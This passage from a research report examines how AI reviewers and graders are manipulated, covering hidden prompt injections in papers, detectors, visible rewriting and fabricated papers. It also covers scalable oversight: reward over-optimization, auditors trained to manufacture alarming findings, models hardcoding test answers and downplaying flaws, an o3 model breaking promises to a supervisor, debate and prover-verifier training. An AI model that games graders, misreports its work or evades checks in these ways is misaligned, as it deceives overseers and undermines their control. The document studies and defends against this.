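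Training clearly helped, but manipulation still raised wrongful acceptances from 30% to 45%. On that measure, several rounds of training did barely better than one. *SafeReview*'s advantage in ranking is larger, but it also ranked clean papers slightly better than the original model did, so part of that advantage doesn't come from resisting manipulation. Training doesn't seem to have harmed honest authors, unlike the résumé defences. It requires a model whose weights the overseer can change, which rules out most commercial ones. The tests also covered only inserted instructions in computer science papers.

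### What a flag is worth

A detector is meant to flag manipulated documents so that the overseer can clean or investigate them. Zhou and colleagues found that the performance of their separate detector depended on how its prompt was written. It caught 97% of hidden instructions when the prompt described the reviewer's job, but 88% when the prompt simply asked it to look for hidden instructions. The simpler prompt also left four times as many papers clearly overrated.

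Long documents are hard for detectors. PromptGuard 2, a widely available detector, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Xin and colleagues had to split a typical paper into about 25 overlapping pieces. They rejected the paper if the detector flagged any piece. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean pieces, independently of one another, this rule would reject 72% of clean papers.

Xin and colleagues report that PromptGuard 2 led to the rejection of 88% of papers that deserved acceptance, and conclude that it has trouble distinguishing injected text from ordinary content. The comparison doesn't quite support this conclusion, because all the papers apparently contained injected text and many of the rejections may have been correct detections. It does show that rejecting every flagged paper is a poor way to identify good papers.

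Even an accurate detector has trouble when manipulation is rare. Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 documents, 100 of which are manipulated. The detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulated documents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 1% of documents are manipulated, slightly more than half of the flagged submitters are innocent. A flag would be right 91% of the time if 10% of documents were manipulated, but only 9% of the time if 0.1% were. An overseer therefore can't tell how far to trust a flag from the detection and false-alarm rates a vendor advertises without also knowing roughly how common manipulation is.

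So a flag should lead to a check by a person, not to a rejection. For hidden text the check is quick, because the detector can point to a passage and the person can find it in the original file. If people confirm 95% of the true flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, about 90 guilty and 5 innocent submitters would still be flagged. At five minutes each, checking the 194 flagged documents takes about 16 hours, whereas checking all 10,000 would take over 800. But the person must be able to catch the detector's mistakes, and someone who sees only the words "hidden text detected" will tend to accept the flag.

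The submitter should then see the passage and be able to explain it, because a template or a co-author may have put it there. In the meantime, the AI reviewer can score the cleaned version so that an innocent submitter doesn't lose their place. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes similar arrangements at two conferences. EMNLP sends flags to senior people for verification, and ICLR has several people check each case and allows appeals. These safeguards matter more when penalties are severe, which they must be if audits are rare and still meant to deter people.

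### Why visible rewriting gets through

These defences can't detect rewriting that changes only a paper's presentation. The visible page matches the extracted text, and there is no command for the model to ignore. Marking the submission off from the model's instructions doesn't help either, because the rewritten text is what the overseer asked the model to judge. The reviewers in Yang and colleagues' experiment worked from the finished PDF, and rewriting still raised their ratings.

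A better detector wouldn't solve this because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the same edit can clarify one paper and oversell another, depending on whether the new framing fits the science. Detectors of AI-written text only estimate whether AI was used, and most venues allow authors some help from AI. Their results are also unstable. Wang and colleagues describe an audit of 969 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, in which one detector gave 28.2% of them its maximum AI score when run on whole documents. When it was run on 100-word pieces, the share flagged with high confidence was 12.7%. Limits on the number of applications don't help either.

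Few researchers have tested defences against rewriting that changes only a paper's presentation, which is a vague target. Wang and colleagues' chapter on defences covers tests against hidden instructions, manipulated figures and fabricated tables, but none against this kind of rewriting.

The nearest evidence comes from *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways to reduce bias when language models compare two answers. Four of the five models preferred the answer with more formatting in 73% to 97% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 57%. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced a measure of this bias by about a quarter, from 0.76 to 0.60 for one Gemini model and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Formatting is also much easier to discount than a well-argued claim to novelty.

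### Several different reviewers

If submitters tune against one model, the overseer could average the scores of several. Yang and colleagues' transfer results give a rough idea of how much this would help. Tuned papers gained an average of 1.42 points from the model they were tuned against. They would have gained 1.06 from a panel averaging the scores of the study's three models, so the panel would have removed only about a quarter of the gain. It would probably remove less if submitters tuned against all three.

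Running one model several times is no substitute. Xin and colleagues' system averaged four reviews by the same model, and in 140 papers they examined closely, inserted text reduced the standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 to 0.09. In most cases all four ratings were the same, almost always a 6, the lowest accepting score. An editor who sees such unusual agreement would do better to inspect the file than to take it for a strong consensus. Visible rewriting had a similar but weaker effect in Li and colleagues' experiment.

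Models from different companies can also prefer the same writing when people find it harder to read. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each reviewed two sets of rewrites of about 70 paragraphs from papers. Both models scored the same set higher on all four criteria and criticised it less often for being unclear, but human readers found that set harder to read. A panel of these two models would have agreed on the wrong judgement about clarity, and only a human reader could have revealed the error.

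The rule for combining verdicts can matter more than the choice of models. Mu and colleagues had three models classify the same 463 pairs of jobs and candidates. One called 80% of them a match and another 20%, and all three agreed in 21% of cases. An employer who required all three to approve would pass at most 20% of the candidates, while one who required any single approval would pass at least 80%. The models' scores need to be on a common scale before they are averaged.

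### Removing the presentation before scoring

Visible tuning works through wording and framing, so the overseer could neutralize both before the AI reviewer sees the document. *Judging the Judges* recommends doing this for formatting. A more thorough approach would be to have a model restate every sentence in neutral terms.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives detailed instructions for this kind of rewriting, although their purpose was to hide whether a person or an AI had written a peer review comment. The first pass removes first-person wording, emphatic adjectives and hedges. The second reduces each sentence to a plain statement of 12 to 18 words, with no recommendation or evaluation. For example, advice to add an experiment becomes a statement that the experiment is absent.

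Neutral rewriting might have undone the best trick in Yang and colleagues' case study by turning "complementary data regimes" back into two datasets. But nobody seems to have tested it against a submitter who tunes for AI reviewers. Removing hedges can turn a cautious finding into an exaggerated one. The rewriting model might also keep a flattering interpretation because it looks like a fact, or make mistakes that the author never sees. It reads the submitter's text, so it needs the same protection from hidden instructions as the reviewer does. The two-ticket scheme for résumés is a milder version of this idea, because the employer's rewrite is only a second chance and can't lower anyone's score.

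A stricter defence is to reduce each submission to fixed fields, which leaves out most of the prose. *SGHA* (2026), a system for finding research problems, converts proposals from different sources into a common form with fields such as problem statement, expected contribution, evaluation plan and risks. Language models then judge the forms without seeing which method produced each proposal. If the original contains nothing for a field, the system leaves that field marked as not provided.

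That last rule would be useful in a review form. An AI reviewer reading a persuasive discussion may miss that the paper has no control experiment, but an empty field marked "control experiment" is hard to overlook. However, unusual work may not fit the form. The form also doesn't protect against false entries. *SGHA* used its form to make comparisons fair and didn't test whether anyone could game it.

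Yang and colleagues propose something similar for papers. The AI reviewer would score soundness first, using only the methods, experiments and results, and judge the writing separately. The model scoring soundness would have to work without the abstract, introduction and discussion, because asking for two marks wouldn't be enough. Conference forms already ask for both, and Li and colleagues' new abstracts raised the soundness mark anyway. Even without those sections, authors could tune how they describe their methods.

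### Checking the evidence

Rewriting a paper doesn't change the results its code produces, so checking the underlying evidence is the most promising defence against both exaggerated and invented claims.

Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Luo and others in which access to code, logs and records of each run raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%. The extra material exposed errors that were hard to see in the paper. If half of the audited items contained errors, 55% would be barely better than guessing.

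Without such material, AI reviewers may not notice whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych on 133 accepted papers. It compared 391 edits that broke an essential link between evidence and claim with 540 harmless edits, and the AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Current models are better at finding errors than the models tested in most of these studies, but they still can't check data they don't have.

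The equivalent for a résumé is to ask the university about the degree, or to give the candidate a task that requires the claimed skill. For a grant proposal, it might be to request the raw data behind the preliminary results. These checks take time and raise privacy questions, and some research involves nothing a reviewer could run. A dishonest author can also fabricate logs, though fabricating a complete and consistent set takes far more work than changing a sentence.

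An employer who checks only the five finalists will catch a liar among them, but won't recover the honest applicant whom the liar displaced in the first round. A quick check of everyone near the first-round cutoff might do more good than a thorough check of the finalists.

### Random human review

An overseer can have people judge a random sample of submissions from scratch and compare their verdicts with the AI's. This is the only defence here that compares the score f directly with an estimate of merit V, so in principle it covers all four kinds of tuning. It can also reveal tuning that nobody thought of, which every other defence can miss.

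The sample that humans review has to include documents the AI rejected, because tuned submissions displaced the people who wrote them. The human reviewers also shouldn't see the AI's verdict before reaching their own, because they may repeat its mistake if its review was inflated.

Random review detects widespread inflation more easily than rare cases. Suppose the difference between human and AI scores for the same paper has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the overseer knows the average difference from before anyone tuned. With 300 papers in the sample, the average difference has a standard error of 0.09. If every author tuned and gained 1.2 points, the shift would be obvious. If only 5% did, the average would move by 0.06 points, and the overseer would need a sample of about 2,400 papers to notice it. Sampling more heavily just above the acceptance bar should help, since successful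 tuning will tend to put papers there.

People also disagree with one another. Mu and colleagues asked three annotators with software hiring experience to judge 61 job-candidate pairs. All three agreed on whether the candidate matched the job in only 41% of cases, compared with 25% for three coin tosses. One person's verdict is therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong about a particular candidate. Averages over many documents are more useful, and the overseer needs two or three people to judge individual disputes.

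### Testing a defence before relying on it

Defences do worse against submitters who adapt to them than against fixed examples. An overseer who wants to know how a defence will perform therefore needs to hire people to try to beat it. These attackers should know how the defence works, have a realistic number of attempts, and not be the people who built it.

The results for GPT-5.4 show that testing with a fixed example can be misleading. In one of the earlier experiments, an overt command raised its rating for fewer than 10% of papers. When Xin and colleagues gave it 300 papers containing text from their trained opponent, the share of rejected papers that it wrongly accepted rose from 33% to 52%. They had not trained the opponent against GPT-5.4. The opponent also wrote its text in one attempt, without seeing any scores for the paper, so even *SafeReview*'s results don't show what a submitter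 could do with repeated feedback.

The test should use the overseer's actual model and real files, and count changed decisions instead of detected attacks. To show that false alarms affect fewer than one clean document in 1,000, the overseer would need to test about 3,000 clean documents with no false alarms. These should include scans, unusual templates and work by people writing in a second language, since false alarms are unlikely to affect all submitters equally.

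Visible rewriting needs a separate test. Yang and colleagues suggest testing an AI reviewer before it is used by changing only the presentation of a set of papers and measuring how much its scores change. They have released their papers and method for this purpose. Experts would also need to rate both versions blind. If the AI's score rises by 0.8 points and the experts' by 0.6, most of the AI's increase reflects better explanation. If only the AI's score rises, it is responding to changes that experts don't value, which no filter will fix.

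A passing result applies only to the system that was tested. Mu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini at two settings, one that let it reason at length and a cheaper one that allowed very little reasoning. With no defence in place, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time at the first setting and 95% at the second. An employer who switched to the cheaper setting would have to repeat the tests.

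## When the submitter is an AI system: the evidence for scalable oversight

In most of the cases so far, a person decided to tune a document and stood to gain from the result. Scalable oversight involves two other kinds of submitter: an AI developer that files safety documents with an auditor or regulator who reads them with AI, and a model whose work another model grades. The evidence about authors and applicants applies to these two cases to different degrees.

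### People, companies and models

The table compares the submitters on the conditions that decide how far tuning can go. The entries for developers are mostly inference.

| | Author or job applicant | Developer filing safety documents | Model graded by another model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tries | A few, or dozens with the right software | Unlimited drafts but few filings | Very many during training |
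| Access to the grader | Usually only a similar model | A similar model, or one the developer built | Scores from the real grader throughout training |
| Fear of punishment | Strong for a professor, weak for someone sending out 300 résumés | Lawsuits, lost contracts, new regulation | Nothing comparable, though a low score changes the model |
| Checking the truth | Possible but slow | Requires access to the company's models and records | Automatic for some tasks, such as code with tests, and very hard for others |
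| Overseer's control over the submitter | Almost none | Little | Can copy, test, retrain or discard it |

The developer is most like the public companies that adjusted their annual reports for machine readers. But the auditor's language model could easily come from one of the companies under audit. Unlike a job applicant, that company would have the model's weights, so it could calculate which wording the model would rate most favorably.

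An overseer has far more control over a model than over a person. Researchers have taught two copies of a language model different stories about what the overseer wants and compared how they behaved, which nobody could do with a job applicant.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write AI research papers without doing any research. Given a topic, its program invented results, drew figures from them and assembled a complete paper. Each paper used one of five persuasive strategies, or all five. This goes further than rewriting only a paper's presentation, because the evidence itself was false.

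Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored each paper, and the average score determined whether it passed. Jiang and colleagues set two thresholds using 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. They chose the stricter one, 7, because it brought the panel's acceptance rate on real papers closest to the conference's 32%. They chose the looser one, 6.67, because human reviewers had probably accepted at least half of the real papers scoring above it.

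| Strategy | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraordinary gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Impressive-looking statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The paper's headline figure of 82% is for the most successful strategy at the looser threshold. Each score is the average of three reviewers' whole-number ratings, so the two thresholds differ by only one point from one reviewer. At the stricter threshold, submissions with selective comparisons did about as well as ordinary real submissions, while those claiming extraordinary gains did about twice as well. Reviewers should be more suspicious of surprisingly large results, but these reviewers mostly gave them higher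 scores.

Reviewers that noticed integrity problems often accepted the paper anyway. The model o3, which raised nearly all the integrity concerns, still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the figure reached 100% in three of the six set-ups. But o4-mini flagged only 2% to 8% of the roughly 100 papers in each set-up, so each of its percentages is based on only a handful of papers.

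A committee that read these reviews would therefore have seen some warnings that the scores did not reflect. An overseer who triages by score alone misses them. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted.

They also added a compulsory fabrication check to the review. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. In a test on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated ones with this check but wrongly flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models did no better than guessing.

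The writing program never saw the reviewers' scores, so it could not tune its papers to them. A program that could revise its papers in response to the scores would probably have done better. But no people reviewed the fabricated papers, and human referees also take reported data on trust, so the study can't show that the AI reviewers were easier to fool than humans. The reviewing models are old now, and they had no code or data to check.

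### Agents that argue for what they are given

*PseudoBench* (2026) tests AI systems that write papers, not ones that review them. It covers seven research agents, which are programs that plan work, run code and write up the results. Six used GPT-5.4 and one used Claude Opus 4.7. *PseudoBench* gave the agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, including one for a perpetual motion machine, and asked for a complete paper supporting each claim.

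The agents took between 3.5 and 14 minutes per paper on average and refused outright at most 4% of the time. Of the remaining papers, between 1.5% and 13% in effect rejected the claim they were supposed to support.

The study's main result is that the best agent had a "resistance" of only 27.4%. This number is hard to interpret because resistance is 100 minus the average of three scores, for the paper's quality, faithfulness to the claim and persuasiveness. An agent therefore gains resistance points for bad formatting and loses them for good writing, even when its paper refutes the claim.

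In a second, more informative test, the researchers gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a neutral prompt instead, and the share of papers that in effect rejected the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%. This suggests that much of the problem was the agent doing what the user asked, but it still supported the pseudoscience about half the time when nobody had told it to.

This matters for developers' safety documents because the developer writes the prompt. An agent asked for the best argument that a model is safe will probably write a more flattering document than one asked for a balanced assessment, even if both have the same test results.

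### Training as repeated tuning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that a grader scored highly. This resembles Yang and colleagues' repeated revisions of a paper, but training involves many more rounds, and each round changes the model instead of the document. A habit the model picks up will also appear in its later work.

A grader that is a learned model is called a reward model. Training too hard against one is called over-optimization, an example of Goodhart's law. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the score the large model gave it.

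They measured optimization by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gain in true score, R, fitted two simple formulas:

R = d(α − βd) when the software picks the best of n answers,

R = d(α − β ln d) with reinforcement learning.

A larger α means the grader is more informative to begin with, and a larger β means its errors take over sooner. For the best of n answers, d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). Here is the curve for a hypothetical grader with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

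| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The small grader's score keeps rising down the table, but the true score peaks at around 100 answers. Choosing from 10,000 gives a lower true score than choosing from 16. The curve for reinforcement learning has a similar shape. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true gain peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is about 12.

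Optimization helped at first because the small grader's scores partly tracked quality, so training against an imperfect grader can be worthwhile if it stops before quality starts to fall. The rewriting experiments on papers, by contrast, kept the evidence fixed, which ruled out most honest ways to raise the score. Even when training does improve quality, the grader's score doesn't show when quality has peaked, so the overseer needs an occasional independent measurement, such as expert review of a random sample.

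The exact numbers from 2022 are now only of historical interest, since the models were tiny by current standards and the "truth" was another model. But the same kind of failure still occurs. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation by itself. One was based on how concerning the findings were, and the other used targets in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. In both cases the auditor learned to game the reward, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

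Asking a judge to compare two investigations of the same target worked better, perhaps because exaggeration is easier to spot beside a more careful report on the same facts. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms low. With both changes, the trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang could tell which conclusions were correct because they had planted the behaviours themselves, an advantage that an overseer of real work usually lacks.

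Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists other ways current models try to score well on tasks, including writing code that contains the expected test answers and downplaying problems in their work. The downplaying resembles what the rewriting experiments did to papers, except that the model does it to its own work.

### Siding with the grader

Training could teach a model many narrow tricks that each work on one kind of task. It could also teach the model to infer what a grader rewards and act on that, which would be more worrying because the habit could carry over to new graders.

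*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is hard to detect because it behaves exactly like one that follows its developer's intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour), therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developer intended.

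They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred coding style A while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred style B. The other copy's documents had the preferences reversed. The measure was

grader gap = P(A | grader prefers A, leadership prefers B) − P(A | grader prefers B, leadership prefers A).

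A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The opposing party is necessary because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it, so a model that wrote in the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of a prompt because a capable model may treat a strange claim in its prompt as a test.

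They applied this to several stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to authority.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

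| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late-stage model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of these documents, so documents about finishing the task changed little. This suggests that it was already acting as if finishing was what counted. Documents about honesty made it more honest than the early-stage model had been under the same conditions.

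In the theory of audits, submitters respond to how often they believe they will be audited, and the late-stage model seems to have responded similarly to its beliefs about the grader. That is partly encouraging, because an overseer who actually rewards honesty might get a lot of it from such a model. But the honesty would depend on the model believing that someone is grading for honesty, and many real tasks have no grader.

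Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. On short coding tasks, models they had trained to please one party showed the largest gap in that party's favour. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that a version of Kimi K2.5 with weaker cheating habits changed far less, as expected if the method works.

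The o3 results come from models that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety, so they don't show how the released model behaves. The trend also varied between coding tests and may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3. The null result is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the finding for o3.

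### Why such habits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij led the work, which involved researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about what training favours with measurements of each selection pressure.

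A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If attempts spread in proportion to their reward, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward + transmission.

The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when attempts with the trait tend to score better. The transmission term covers changes in the trait that don't come from selection.

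Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 70% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. The average reward is then 0.54. The covariance between reasoning about the grader and reward is 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.032. Dividing this by 0.54 shows that the share of attempts that reason about the grader rises by about 6 percentage points, to 26%. If the success rates stay the same, the share reaches 57% after five rounds. Real training moves in smaller steps, but a modest advantage can still build up quickly.

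Selection depends on correlation, so a trait that tends to appear in successful attempts can spread without causing any of the success. In the hitchhiking experiment, researchers trained a model on school maths problems while tracking features of its internal activity. To isolate selection, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it became more or less common, although the size and path of the change differed between features.

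Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes a similar prediction. Suppose training consists of 10,000 rounds spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets reinforcement in at most 100 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards could get it in all 10,000. With only one kind of task, the trick could get just as much reinforcement and would probably win if it was more common to begin with.

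If this is right, it complicates a standard remedy for narrow tricks, which is to add tasks on which they fail. Reward-seeking doesn't fail on those tasks if the grader judges them correctly, so the added variety might favour it. Developers would then need tasks on which the grader's judgments differ from their own, and a way, outside the grader's control, to reward the right answer.

### Debate

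Debate and prover–verifier training are both designed for a submitter that has had a lot of practice. They are meant to give the judge help that improves as the submitter improves.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers, a weaker judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. If one system hides a weak point behind persuasive wording, the other gains by exposing it, so the judge doesn't have to find every flaw alone. The debaters can also narrow their dispute to a single step for the judge to check. For an argument with 1,000 steps, ten rounds are enough if in each round they identify which half of the remaining steps contains the disputed one.

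Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. Optimizing the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The opposite happened when researchers tuned papers for an AI reviewer, perhaps because no opponent pointed out the papers' weaknesses.

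The advantage may be smaller in other settings. The 2025 study *Confirmation bias* found no overall benefit from the simple oversight methods it tested with human judges. In one of its two experiments, though, seeing arguments for both answers helped the judges when the AI was wrong.

The main objection to debate is that a dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that the honest debater can't find the error, even though it knows the argument is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge then has to weigh a detailed case against a vague objection.

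*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a solution in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability and doesn't have to say exactly where the error is. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest prover can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

The crucial assumption is stability, meaning that the conclusion can't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An argument with 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be right, has a 90% chance of being right if each step has a 99.99% chance, but only a 37% chance if each step has a 99.9% chance. Hardly anyone could tell those two step probabilities apart, so the guarantee wouldn't cover this kind of argument, which may include some important safety arguments.

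Debate also can't supply missing evidence. An opposing debater might have told the *BadScientist* reviewers that a result was implausibly good, but couldn't have shown that nobody ran the experiment.

### Prover–verifier training

In prover–verifier training, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) learns to check them. Kirchner and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), used school maths problems with known answers. Training rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated for several rounds.

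Over these rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge correctly. The helpful prover also got fewer answers right than a model trained only for correctness. An overseer might accept the lower accuracy, since a solution that people can check may be more useful than a somewhat more accurate one that they can't.

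*SafeReview* used a similar idea, training a paper reviewer against an opponent, but its results were weaker. The approach suits mathematics better because a wrong step is wrong however the prover describes it, whereas the importance of a research paper is partly a matter of opinion.

The main objection is that training the two roles requires knowing which solutions are correct, and in scalable oversight people often don't know. Developers could train the verifier on problems with known answers and hope that its skill carries over, or they could plant errors in otherwise sound work, as the AAAI organisers did to test their reviewer. With either approach, the verifier might still miss kinds of error that were absent from its training.

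### Developers' safety documents

Six AI companies have promised the White House audits that could soon produce many more safety documents. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), so they may hire the auditors before settling the standards.

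The agreement has little formal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding, and Faisal notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the deadline. The government's task force has used stronger language about incidents, telling the companies to report them and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The companies could also lose contracts and damage their reputations, so fabricating a test result would be a serious risk even without a fine, but describing a real, disappointing result in favorable terms would be much less risky.

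How much such wording matters will depend on what "monitoring" means. An auditor who runs tests on the model and reads the raw logs can check the developer's account against the evidence, but one who gets only the developer's documents is in much the same position as a journal referee. If that auditor also used AI to read the documents, the rewriting experiments would be directly relevant, though they involved research papers and not safety reports. For example, a developer could describe two narrow tests as complementary evidence of safety, much as Yang and colleagues' revised paper did with its two datasets.

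Several of the defences for papers should work here too. An auditor could require the test data along with the report, use a fixed form that makes missing tests obvious, and read the documents with a model from a company that isn't under audit. Using an outside model would deny the developer access to the grader's weights and limit any self-preference. An auditor has only a few companies to review, so it can give each one far more human reading than a conference with 30,000 submissions can give each paper.

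The two cases of AI submission may also merge. Rosu and Wang report that developers increasingly use automated auditors to test their models before release. If the results go into a safety document, part of what the overseer reads will depend on a model that may have been trained against a judge. Rosu and Wang's auditors exaggerated problems when trained with a poor reward, but a reward that favoured reassuring findings could presumably teach an auditor to play problems down. The developer's staff might not know this had happened, so the overseer would need the test transcripts, because asking staff whether they tuned the document wouldn't reveal it.
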